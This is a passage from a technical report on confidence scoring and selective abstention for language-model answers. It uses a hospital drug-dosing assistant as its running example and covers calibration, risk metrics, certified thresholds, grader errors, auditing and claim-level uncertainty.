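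| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and some of them were repeated errors. The probe gave the zero-entropy answers a range of risk scores, which were often higher for the wrong ones.

To test the scores in practice, Phillips and colleagues set target risks from 5% to 30%. For each target, they chose the loosest threshold that met it on about 150 calibration answers, then measured the actual risk on about 150 test answers. The "gap" below is the average distance between target and actual risk across the four models, in percentage points.

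| Score | Trivia: AUROC | Trivia: gap | Biomedical: AUROC | Biomedical: gap | Medical exams: AUROC | Medical exams: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65 | 19 | 0.66 | 28 | 0.62 | 55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 8 | 0.76 | 11 | 0.70 | 41 |
| Probe | 0.80 | 6 | 0.72 | 22 | 0.66 | 49 |
| Token probability and probe | 0.81 | 6 | 0.73 | 16 | 0.66 | 53 |
| Semantic entropy and probe | 0.84 | 5 | 0.74 | 16 | 0.69 | 49 |

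Two scores with equal AUROC can behave differently. For Gemma on trivia, semantic entropy and the probe both had an AUROC of 0.752, but the gap was 21.5 points for semantic entropy and 7.4 for the probe.

The floor on risk is clearest for Ministral on the biomedical questions, where no entropy score could bring the risk down to 15% while accepting more than a trivial share of the answers. When Phillips and colleagues tuned the threshold to a stricter target, the actual risk stayed well above that target. Luck on the calibration set may explain part of the gap. If a threshold accepts ten calibration answers from a group with a 15% error rate, all ten will be correct about one time in five, and the threshold will appear to meet any target. Adding the probe lowered the floor and brought the actual risk closer to the target. Choosing by AUROC alone would have favoured semantic entropy (0.811,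 against 0.791 with the probe added), although the combination had the lower excess AURC (0.114 against 0.132).

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the two signals generally helps. Their detailed results support this strongly for token probability, where adding the probe cut the gap on trivia from 19 points to 6. They support it less strongly for semantic entropy, which was already the best single score on average. On the trivia and biomedical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy narrowed the gap for Gemma and Ministral but widened it for Llama and Qwen.

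The medical exam questions were the clearest exception. The models got only 17% to 23% of them right, and Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when accuracy is so low. For Ministral, adding the probe to semantic entropy cut the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628 and widened the gap from 20 points to 53. A wide gap doesn't always mean danger, so a hospital would want to know what caused it. If a system abstained on every question, Phillips and colleagues used the model's base error rate as its actual risk, which also produced a wide gap. The measure also treats a risk below the target as just as bad as one above it.

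The experiment can't show how any of these scores would perform at a 1% limit. The lowest target was 5%, and at 30% coverage the test set has about 45 accepted answers, so one error moves the risk by more than two percentage points. Larger models may also behave differently. But a hospital can run the same test on its own questions, with more answers and a stricter target.

### Ranking and calibration on clinical questions

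*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared four confidence scores: average token probability, the probability of the whole answer, stated confidence and semantic entropy. The tests used ten open models and 1,810 clinical questions from eleven specialties. Six of the models were general-purpose, two were reasoning models and two had extra biomedical training. For most models, semantic entropy came closest to combining a high AUROC with a low calibration error. The scores that need only one pass mostly did badly on both measures, and neither reasoning nor biomedical models were consistently better than general ones.

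The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest AUROC with semantic entropy, but that would be a poor reason to choose it. It was among the worst calibrated, and it got only 51% of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions right. At a 1% risk limit, even with a perfect ranking, at most 52% of its answers could be accepted, compared with 85% for DeepSeek-R1-70B, which got 84% right. Estienne and colleagues warn against comparing AUROCs between systems that give different answers, because this is like comparing scores on two different datasets. One model's errors may be easier to spot.

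A score can also be better calibrated than another but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For the two reasoning models, Testoni and Calixto trained a regression to predict correctness from three features of the reasoning text: its length, the number of self-directed questions and the number of times "Wait" appeared. For DeepSeek, the regression's score had a lower calibration error than semantic entropy (0.014 against 0.051) but also a lower AUROC (0.793 against 0.837). The results also varied by type of question. On questions about procedures and operations, the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate of the ten models, but semantic entropy had worse ranking and calibration for it than for the other six models in that comparison.

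Testoni and Calixto did not adjust the four scores to fit observed accuracy. Doing so could move a model far to the left on the plots, but would move it up only slightly, if at all.

### Turning raw scores into probabilities

Binning, described earlier, is one way to recalibrate scores with a calibration set. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compares four others. Temperature scaling, the simplest, fits a single number *T*. It can work on a confidence score *s* between 0 and 1 by first converting it to log-odds, *z* = ln[*s* / (1 − *s*)], and then calculating

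*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

If *T* is 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.50 stays at 0.50. Logistic fitting, or Platt scaling, replaces *z*/*T* with *az* + *b*, so it can also shift all the scores up or down.

Isotonic fitting finds the best-fitting set of steps that never go down as the raw score rises, without assuming a formula. Suppose the calibration set has 100 answers at each of four scores and, from the lowest score to the highest, 60, 80, 70 and 90 are correct. The drop from 80 to 70 breaks the rule, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a probability of 0.75.

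These methods can greatly reduce calibration error. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), simple rescaling reduced it from 0.286 to 0.053 for one model and from 0.189 to 0.037 for another. In one case, temperature scaling raised the error from 0.093 to 0.144 because the model's stated probabilities took only a few values. Logistic fitting reduced the error in that case to 0.007. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) used isotonic fitting for stated confidence, with 500 labelled tickets per model.

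Isotonic fitting can overestimate the probability that the highest-scoring answers are correct. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) points out that if every calibration answer in the highest group is correct, the fitted probability is exactly 1. With 30 answers in that group, this would happen about one time in five even if the true error rate were 5%. Chow's rule would then accept every new answer that scored in that group, however costly an error was.

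The calibration set should also record whether each individual answer was right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from how often the model gets the question right over many attempts. A model that gives the right dose seven times in ten has a success rate of 0.7 on that question, but a nurse sees only one answer, which may be one of the three wrong ones.

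As with detector B earlier, none of these methods can fix a bad ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) notes that a strictly increasing adjustment leaves AUROC and every measure based on the risk-coverage curve unchanged. Such an adjustment changes where the threshold should go but can't make one score preferable to another. Isotonic fitting can change the measures slightly by creating ties. For detector D, perfect recalibration would give the top group a probability of 600/610, or 0.984. The hospital would then correctly see that no group of answers meets a 1% limit, but the ten errors would still be in the top group.

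Experiments agree with the mathematics. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested six models as content moderators, withholding the least confident half of the decisions lowered risk more than withholding a random half. The size of the benefit tracked how well the confidence scores ranked correct decisions above wrong ones, not the calibration error. Improving the ranking requires new information. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling on a small Gemma model improved calibration but brought the model's ranking no closer to perfect, while combining five fine-tuned copies of the model improved both.

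### Scoring the whole system with one number

Researchers who compare many systems want one number for each, and AURC is the most common choice. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC is a weighted error rate. Each error gets a weight of −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of answers with the same or lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 for an error at the 50th percentile of confidence, 2.3 at the 90th and 4.6 at the 99th.

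Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting is excessive. On a standard set of images, AURC preferred one method to another that was both more accurate and better at ranking. The better method lost because of a few high-confidence errors among 446 in total, and the images involved were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. They propose an alternative, AUGRC, that averages the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. With accuracy *a*, it equals

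AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

This metric depends only on AUROC and accuracy, so it gives C and D the same value, 0.016. That may suit a researcher who doesn't know how people will use a method. For a hospital with a 1% limit, AURC's heavy weighting of confident errors is an advantage, provided someone checks by hand that those errors are real.

Estienne and colleagues object to AURC for a different reason, which is that it depends only on the order of the scores. A system that is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.99 can get the same AURC as one that is right 99% of the time, but users who rely on the number to decide whether to accept an answer would fare much worse with the first system. Their alternative, ECUAS, measures the cost to such a user. Let *u* be one minus the confidence, and let *γ* be the cost of a check as a share of the cost of an error, which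 is *c*/*L* in the hospital's terms. The user accepts an answer if *u* is at most *γ* and rejects it otherwise. A rejection has a cost of *γ*, an accepted error has a cost of 1, and an accepted correct answer has no cost. ECUAS averages this cost over all values of *γ*, with weights proportional to *γ*^(*n* − 1).

The value of *n* determines which users count most. Setting *n* = 1 weights all values of *γ* equally, while *n* = 0 gives the most weight to low values, where an error is far worse than a check. For open-ended answers with *n* = 0, the penalty is *u* for a correct answer and *u* − ln *u* for a wrong one.

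| Confidence | Correct, *n* = 0 | Wrong, *n* = 0 | Wrong, *n* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 1.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.62 | 1.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.00 |

Estienne and colleagues recommend setting *n* = 0 in ECUAS where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, because the penalty then keeps growing as confidence rises. They tested this setting on 455 trivia questions whose answers they had checked by hand. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stated confidence and the probability of the whole answer had almost the same AURC (0.024 and 0.025), but ECUAS was 0.462 for stated confidence and 0.272 for the probability. The probability was better calibrated and also ranked answers better.

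The objection is strong if each nurse sees the score and decides what to do with it, but weaker if the hospital sets one threshold from its own labelled answers, because that threshold corrects for scores that are too high or too low. Estienne and colleagues concede that their metrics may not suit users who set the threshold this way and don't need interpretable scores. AURC also measures only the part of the problem that recalibration can't fix. Recalibrating every system first would make a comparison using ECUAS fair.

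Even then, it wouldn't settle the choice between C and D.

| Measure | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| ECUAS, *n* = 0, after perfect recalibration (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| Coverage at 1% risk | 60% | 0% |
| Coverage at 5% risk | 60% | 88% |

D sorts the less confident answers better, which offsets its ten confident errors in three of the four averages and nearly offsets them in the fourth, AURC. A hospital that already knows its risk limit should therefore ask a vendor for coverage at that limit, measured on the hospital's own kinds of question, and for the number of accepted answers and errors used to calculate it.

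## Choosing a threshold from labelled answers, and keeping it valid

A hospital can find its coverage at a risk limit only from answers it has graded. Once it has chosen its target, it sets a threshold in six steps.

1. Collect questions that staff really ask, in the proportions in which they ask them. Run them through the exact system that will go live, with the same model, prompt and settings. Take one question per patient, because answers about the same patient tend to be right or wrong together.
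2. Have pharmacists grade each answer as correct or wrong without seeing its confidence score.
3. Sort the answers from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Go down the list, counting accepted answers and errors at each possible threshold. Choose the most lenient threshold that meets the target with some room to spare.
5. Fix that threshold, then collect and grade a fresh batch. From the fresh batch alone, calculate the worst error rate that is still plausible.
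6. If that rate is within the limit, put the threshold into use. If not, choose a stricter threshold or improve the detector, and test again on another fresh batch.

For a limit on selective risk, the pharmacists only have to grade the accepted answers in the fresh batch. An error recall target requires them to grade the flagged answers too, because recall is the share of all errors that were flagged.

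Research papers sometimes stop at step 4. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, takes the lowest threshold at which accuracy on a validation set reaches 75% and applies it directly to the test set. That may be enough for comparing models, but a threshold that only just met the limit on the answers used to choose it will break the limit on new questions about half the time.

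### Why the observed error rate is not a guarantee

Suppose the strict setting accepts 545 answers in the fresh batch and 5 of them are wrong. The observed selective risk is 0.9%, which is under the 1% limit, but the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that the true risk is below about 1.9%. This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true rate at which a batch of this size would still have at least a 5% chance of containing five or fewer errors.

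The calculation is simplest when there are no errors. If the true selective risk is *s*, the chance that *n* accepted answers are all correct is (1 − *s*)^*n*. At *s* = 1%, this chance drops below 5% when *n* reaches 299, so the hospital needs 299 accepted answers without an error to certify a risk under 1%. Certifying a risk under 0.1% takes 2,995. The number needed is approximately 3/*s*.

Error recall works the same way, except that the sample consists of wrong answers. To certify 95% recall, the detector has to flag all 59 of 59 labelled errors, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. Finding 59 errors takes about 590 graded answers when 10% are wrong and 2,950 when 2% are, so certifying recall takes more grading when the model is more accurate.

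Each error in the sample raises the number needed.

| Errors accepted in the sample | Accepted answers needed for selective risk under 1% | Wrong answers needed for error recall above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 208 |

A system can be well within its limit and still fail the test. If its true selective risk is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no errors in 299 accepted answers. Its chance rises to 57% if the test allows up to five errors in 1,049 accepted answers. Before grading starts, the hospital should calculate the chance that a system with the selective risk it hopes for would pass.

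### Trying many thresholds

The bound holds for one threshold, fixed before anyone sees the fresh grades. If the hospital tests several thresholds and keeps whichever passes, a bad one is more likely to pass by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass among *K* independent tests as 1 − (1 − *δ*)^*K*, where *δ* is the chance of a false pass in each test. With *δ* = 5% and ten bad thresholds, that chance is 40%. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so the real chance is lower, but it can be well above 5%. Repeating step 6 until a threshold passes creates the same problem, even with a fresh batch each time.

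*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search as a set of hypothesis tests, one per threshold. The starting assumption in each test is that the threshold breaks the limit. Two simple methods keep the overall chance of a false pass to at most *δ*. The Bonferroni correction tests each threshold at *δ* divided by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing puts the thresholds in order before looking at the grades, usually from strict to lenient, then tests each at the full *δ* and stops at the first failure. It needs no division because a bad threshold can be chosen only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most *δ*.

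Suppose the hospital decides in advance to test four thresholds in this order, with a 1% limit.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Errors | Upper bound on selective risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 0 | 0.60% | pass |
| 0.97 | 800 | 2 | 0.78% | pass |
| 0.95 | 950 | 5 | 1.10% | fail, stop |
| 0.90 | 1,200 | 5 | 0.87% | not tested |

The hospital should use 0.97. The threshold of 0.90 would have passed, because the next 250 answers were all correct, but choosing it would mean continuing the search after a failure without correcting for the extra test. The search should also start at a threshold that accepts at least 299 answers. With fewer, the threshold fails even if every answer is correct, and a failure at the first threshold ends the search without selecting one.

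### Methods with the bound built in

Several published methods combine the search and the bound. The earliest covered here is selection with guaranteed risk, which Geifman and El-Yaniv tested on image classifiers in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The algorithm looks for the threshold by repeatedly halving the sorted list. If the bound at the midpoint is within the limit, it tries a more lenient threshold, and if not, a stricter one. A list of *m* answers takes about log₂ *m* steps, so the algorithm divides *δ* by that number. On a standard set of small photographs, with about 5,000 labelled images, a 1% limit and a *δ* of 0.1%, it accepted 79% of the test images, and the error rate among those was 0.92%.

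Correcting for the search over thresholds increases the number of error-free accepted answers needed to certify a 1% error limit at 95% confidence overall.

| Search | *δ* for each threshold | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, fixed in advance | 5% | 299 |
| Fixed sequence, stopping at the first failure | 5% | 299 |
| Repeated halving of 1,000 answers (10 steps) | 0.5% | 528 |
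| Bonferroni over 100 thresholds | 0.05% | 757 |

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. For each threshold, COIN counts the errors among the accepted calibration answers and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. It picks the most lenient threshold whose bound is within the limit, provided the bounds for all stricter thresholds are too. Because the search stops at the first threshold that fails, COIN doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. On multiple-choice commonsense questions with a 15% limit, it kept 85% of one model's correct answers, 36 percentage points more than an earlier method. The lowest reported limit is about 15%, so the experiments give little evidence of how COIN would perform in a hospital that needs a 1% limit.

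Dong and Shinnou's (2026) CIC method, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, is very similar. Its main theorem assumes a list of *K* thresholds fixed in advance and a bound calculated at *δ*/*K*. The experiments instead use the full *δ* for each threshold, which Dong and Shinnou justify as fixed-sequence testing. But their published algorithm keeps scanning after a failure and returns the most lenient threshold that passes, which would be 0.90 in the four-threshold example above. Neither the theorem nor fixed-sequence testing covers that search. A hospital that uses CIC should either calculate the bound at *δ*/*K* or keep the full *δ* and stop at the first failure.

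CIC's experiments also show that the choice of bound affects whether an acceptable threshold can be found. Besides Clopper–Pearson, Dong and Shinnou tried Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √[ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*)] to the observed error rate. It is quicker to compute but does not account for the observed rate varying less from sample to sample when errors are rare. On trivia questions with a 5% limit, Hoeffding's inequality gave no acceptable threshold in any of 100 random splits of the data for six of the seven models. Clopper–Pearson gave one in every split for three of those six. At a 1% limit, Hoeffding's inequality requires 14,979 error-free answers, compared with 299 for Clopper–Pearson.

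Some recent methods avoid the stopping rule in other ways, with mixed success. One, LEC, picks the most lenient threshold at which the number of errors plus one, divided by the number of accepted answers, is within the limit. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case with 25 calibration answers in which this rule gives an error rate of 20.8% against a limit of 20%. This small overshoot disproves the rule's guarantee. They propose a corrected method, but Learn then Test accepted more answers in 51 of the 60 settings they compared. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers a lighter calculation, but its guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows very large. For a hospital with a few hundred or a few thousand graded answers, the older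 approach of one fixed threshold or a fixed sequence is simpler and safer.

### What the guarantee covers

COIN and CIC guarantee, with a probability of at least 95%, that the procedure either returns no threshold or returns one whose selective risk is within the limit. The 95% accounts for chance in which questions end up in the calibration sample, so about one hospital in twenty could follow the procedure perfectly and still exceed its limit. Selective risk is an average over all accepted answers to questions like those in the sample. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to any single accepted answer a nurse reads, which may be one of the least certain that the threshold accepts.

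When an error limit is nearly out of reach, most calibration samples give no threshold, and those that do may do so only by chance. For one of the CIC models on commonsense questions, 86 of the 100 splits gave no threshold at the 5% limit. The other 14 gave thresholds whose error rate on the test half averaged 5.5%, above the limit. A hospital that gets a threshold only on its third attempt should therefore treat it with suspicion.

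An acceptable average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group of questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set one threshold for all questions with a 10% limit on errors. When the mix of easy and hard questions shifted, the system exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, with *δ* divided among them, eliminated violations in 500 trials for two of the three models. But with one of those two, Qwen3-4B, the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48%, and the error rate was 1.8%, far lower than the limit required.

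Even without a shift, the single threshold broke the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, when it should have done so in at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. They searched 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple testing, which raises the chance of accepting one that doesn't meet the limit. They also counted a violation whenever the error rate on the test half exceeded 10%, which can happen by chance even when the true rate is below 10%.

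Guarantees for separate groups require separate samples. In the earlier example, the strict setting accepted only 87 answers about children per 1,000 questions. To get 299 such answers, the hospital would have to collect about 3,440 questions in their natural proportions, or about 690 if it collected questions about children separately. If it wants one guarantee that holds for five wards at once, each ward's *δ* drops to 1% and the number of accepted answers needed per ward rises from 299 to 459.

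### When the calibration questions differ from the real ones

These guarantees assume that the calibration questions resemble the ones staff will ask. Bakman and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, by choosing thresholds for 19 scoring methods on 500 questions and applying them to 1,000 trivia questions. They measured the average gap between the target error recall and the recall each threshold achieved, across targets from 0 to 100%. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B.

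| Scoring method | Threshold set on trivia | Set on other factual questions | Set on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Average token probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Probe | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

P(True) and semantic entropy missed the target by the same amount when thresholds were set on trivia. Setting them on mathematics instead made the miss seven times as large for P(True) but only twice as large for semantic entropy. A miss of 0.255 could turn a planned recall of 80% into about 55%. Stated confidence did badly even on matching questions, probably because so many answers share the same few values that no threshold comes close to most targets. Across both models, only four of the 19 methods missed by less than 0.10 with all three calibration sets.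 These were semantic entropy, a method that weights token probabilities by how much each token matters to the answer, and two versions of a measure of how widely sampled answers spread.

The measure is limited as a guide to safety decisions because it penalises catching too many errors as much as catching too few. It also averages over every target, including ones like 20% that no hospital would choose, so it doesn't show how far a threshold would miss a 95% target. Moving from mathematics to trivia is a bigger change than most hospitals would make, but a threshold set on pharmacy exam questions could miss its target in the same way on hurried questions from the wards.

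### Tuning to a sensitivity goal: an example from radiotherapy

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, followed much of this procedure in a hospital, using an image classifier rather than a language model. Before radiotherapy, someone outlines the tumour and nearby organs on each slice of a scan, and the classifier labels each outline as acceptable or needing revision. It runs 30 times on each slice with parts of the network randomly switched off, and the average output gives an uncertainty score. If the score is too high, a clinician checks the outline, whichever label the classifier gave it.

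The clinical goal was for the classifier to catch 98% of the bad outlines among those it was certain enough to judge alone. Unlike error recall elsewhere in this report, this recall excludes cases sent to clinicians. Yan and colleagues sorted the outlines from 31 validation patients by uncertainty, calculated recall as they went down the list and set the threshold where recall first dropped below 98%. They then tested it on 31 other patients. For the prostate, 96.8% of slices were below the uncertainty threshold, and the classifier caught 98.6% of the bad outlines among them. For the rectum, recall was 97.9%, just under the goal.

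Because the prostate is the target of the treatment, Yan and colleagues also tried a goal of 100%. This lowered the uncertainty threshold from 0.92 to 0.11 and raised the share of slices sent to clinicians from 3.2% to 33.9%. The classifier then missed nothing on the test patients, but removing the last 1.4% of misses took about ten times as many reviews.

That result is weaker than it looks, because Yan and colleagues put no confidence bound on it. The test set had about 300 bad prostate slices. If all of them had been below the threshold and independent of one another, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that recall was above 99%. But slices from one patient resemble each other, and if we count patients instead, 31 without a miss are consistent with a miss in as many as 9% of future patients. The bad outlines were also synthetic, made by a program that shifted, grew, shrank or roughened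 good ones by a couple of pixels, and real mistakes may look different. A hospital that tested its drug assistant on errors it had planted itself would have the same problem.

### Errors in the grades

All the numbers so far depend on the grades being right. Random grading mistakes make the threshold too strict. At high confidence, correct answers far outnumber wrong ones, so most grading mistakes there turn correct answers into apparent errors. When *IntroConformal* (2026) randomly flipped 15% of the calibration labels for a model that describes images, abstention rose from 25% to 77%, and the true error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%. In *SCOPE* (2026), which sets thresholds for models that compare pairs of answers, many configurations accepted almost nothing with 20% label noise. Far less noise can cause this at a 1% limit, because if graders wrongly fail one correct answer in 100,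 even a perfect system appears to have a selective risk of 1% and can't pass.

Systematic leniency is more dangerous, because it makes the threshold look safer than it is. Suppose the graders pass 20% of the wrong answers. To keep true selective risk under 1%, the hospital then has to certify a measured rate under 0.8%, which takes 373 error-free answers instead of 299. It also has to confirm that the graders pass no more than 20% of wrong answers, which it can do only by having someone regrade a sample of the answers that passed.

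To save money, researchers usually have a program grade the answers. COIN counts a free-text answer as correct if its similarity to a reference sentence reaches 0.7, and CIC uses 0.6. This rule would suit doses poorly, because "400 mg once daily" and "800 mg once daily" differ by one digit. Language models are more flexible graders, but they can be too lenient or too strict. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), they tend to pass wrong answers when they have no reference answer, and when they have one, they repeat its omissions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grading answers to legal questions was too strict, failing 15% of the answers that people judged correct and passing 3% of those that people judged wrong.

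A model grader that agrees closely with people can still give misleading results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that comparisons based on rating scales still produced too many false findings at an agreement of 0.90, and that the rate fell to the expected level only when agreement was above 0.99. Adding more graders of the same kind helps little because their votes are highly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among the votes in a jury of copies of one small model.

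A model grader can still reduce the work if people check it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's two error rates from a sample that people have also graded, then uses them to correct the measured accuracy. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets the grader abstain when its confidence is low, and uses human labels to set a threshold that limits its mistakes on the answers it does grade. For a strict limit, the hospital could have a pharmacist regrade every answer the grader marks wrong, which takes little work and catches those that were actually correct. The pharmacist could also regrade a random sample of the answers it marks correct.

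### Auditing accepted answers

Once the system is live, reviewers see only the flagged answers. If the detector starts to miss more errors, they won't notice, because those errors are among the accepted answers. The hospital should therefore have a pharmacist check a random sample of accepted answers for as long as the system runs. The sample has to include answers with the highest confidence scores, to catch those that are confidently wrong.

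At the European hospital's volume of about 3,000 conversations a month, with one answer each, the strict setting would accept about 1,600 answers. Auditing 300 of them at five minutes each would take 25 hours a month. A selective risk of 0.9% would produce two or three errors in such a sample on average, so finding one is no cause for alarm. If the hospital investigated whenever it found seven or more errors, it would do so in about 2% of months while the risk stayed at 0.9%. If the risk rose to 3%, it would have about an 80% chance of investigating within the first month. With an audit of only 25 answers a month, the hospital couldn't distinguish the two levels of risk for most of a year.

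The same audit gives a rough estimate of error recall. Suppose reviewers find 285 errors among a month's flagged answers, and the audit finds 3 errors in 300 accepted ones. That rate implies about 16 missed errors among all the accepted answers, so recall is about 95%. But the upper bound on the audit's error rate is 2.6%, so recall could be as low as 87%. Pooling several months narrows the range, provided the system stays the same.

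### When to set the threshold again

Changing the model ends the guarantee, because the proof assumes that the calibration and live answers come from the same model with the same settings. Updates by the supplier also end it, so the hospital should ask for a fixed version and for notice before any change.

A new prompt can have the same effect. Bakman and colleagues told the model to be confident and avoid hesitation, as a team might do to make an assistant sound more decisive. Most scoring methods then became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4o-mini, methods based on token probabilities declined most, while those based on agreement among samples declined less. Typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on most methods. Salem and colleagues found that recalibrating on answers produced with the new prompt could restore the guarantee.

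New users ask different questions, even if the software stays the same. If the hospital opens the assistant to its children's ward, the old threshold's guarantee does not apply there. A pharmacist could check every answer on the ward at first, which would protect patients and produce the graded answers needed to set a new threshold. At 20 questions a day, collecting the roughly 690 needed to certify a 1% limit would take about five weeks, if none of the accepted answers was wrong.

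Resetting the threshold after a model or prompt change takes less work than setting it the first time. The hospital can reuse its recent questions and the correct doses that pharmacists have already looked up, so only the new answers need grading. It should still choose the threshold on one part of the questions and certify it on another, and replace old questions as the drugs and patients on the wards change.

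## Long answers and chains of actions

So far the assistant has given short answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose it now writes a discharge summary for a doctor, with 50 factual claims that are each 99% likely to be correct. If errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.99^50, or 61%. For a 99% chance that the whole summary is correct, each claim would have to be 99.98% likely to be correct, or about one error in 5,000 claims.

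Errors in one document are rarely independent, though. If the model misreads the patient's weight, every dose it calculates from that weight may be wrong. The table keeps each claim 99% reliable and changes only how the errors are distributed.

| How errors fall | Summaries with no error | Wrong claims per summary that has any |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same summary | 50% | 1 |
| Independently | 61% | 1.3 |
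| One misreading spoils all 50 claims in 1 summary in 200, and other errors are independent | 77% | 2.2 |
| Always all together | 99% | 50 |

In every row, the summaries contain an average of 0.5 wrong claims. When errors cluster, fewer summaries contain wrong claims, but the affected summaries have more of them on average.

A single confidence score for the whole summary is of little use here. If errors are independent, even a perfectly calibrated score would be around 0.61 for a typical summary. A threshold of 0.95 would flag nearly all summaries, and a pharmacist would have to search the 50 claims in each for an error that often isn't there. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901 (she won it in 1903). A single uncertainty score for the sentence is 0.52, which doesn't show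 the reader which part to check. Separate uncertainty scores for its parts are 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901".

### Scoring each claim

In claim-level scoring, the system splits the text into spans that each make one checkable statement and scores each span. If a span scores below the threshold, the system deletes it, marks it or refers it to a human reviewer.

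SpanUQ does the first two steps with a probe. To create training data, the researchers had a model answer each question once in the normal way and 20 more times with some randomness. A second model split the first answer into claims and recorded whether each of the 20 other answers supported, contradicted or didn't mention each claim. A claim's uncertainty is the number of answers that contradict it divided by the number that mention it. If 12 answers support a claim, 3 contradict it and 5 don't mention it, its uncertainty is 3/15, or 0.2. The probe learned to predict this number in a single pass, so a live system doesn't need the extra samples.

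Five annotators then judged 2,000 spans written by Qwen3-14B and found 18.6% of them wrong. The table shows the error rate among the spans left after removing the most uncertain ones.

| Spans kept | SpanUQ | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| 80% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 16.4% |
| 60% | 7.9% | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 11.8% | 13.5% |

Discarding the most uncertain 20% of spans removes about 204 of the 372 wrong ones and 196 correct ones, for an error recall of 55% and a flag precision of 51%. Reducing the share kept from 80% to 40% removes another 800 spans but only about 118 more errors. This may be partly because the training labels come from agreement among samples, which misses errors that the samples repeat.

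The result is good for single claims but less impressive for whole answers. An answer in the benchmark has about 15 spans. If errors were independent, removing three of the 15 would raise the share of answers with no wrong claim from 5% to 26%. A stronger model would have a much lower error rate to begin with, but its errors would still compound across spans.

### What deletion costs

A hospital could instead set a target for the whole filtered answer, such as a 95% chance that every remaining claim is supported. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on answers that two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, wrote from retrieved documents. For each calibration answer, they found the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim was supported. They then chose a threshold high enough for the target share of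 those answers. With only 30 calibration answers, a 95% target means using the strictest of the 30 thresholds, so one bad calibration answer can determine how much text is removed from all later answers.

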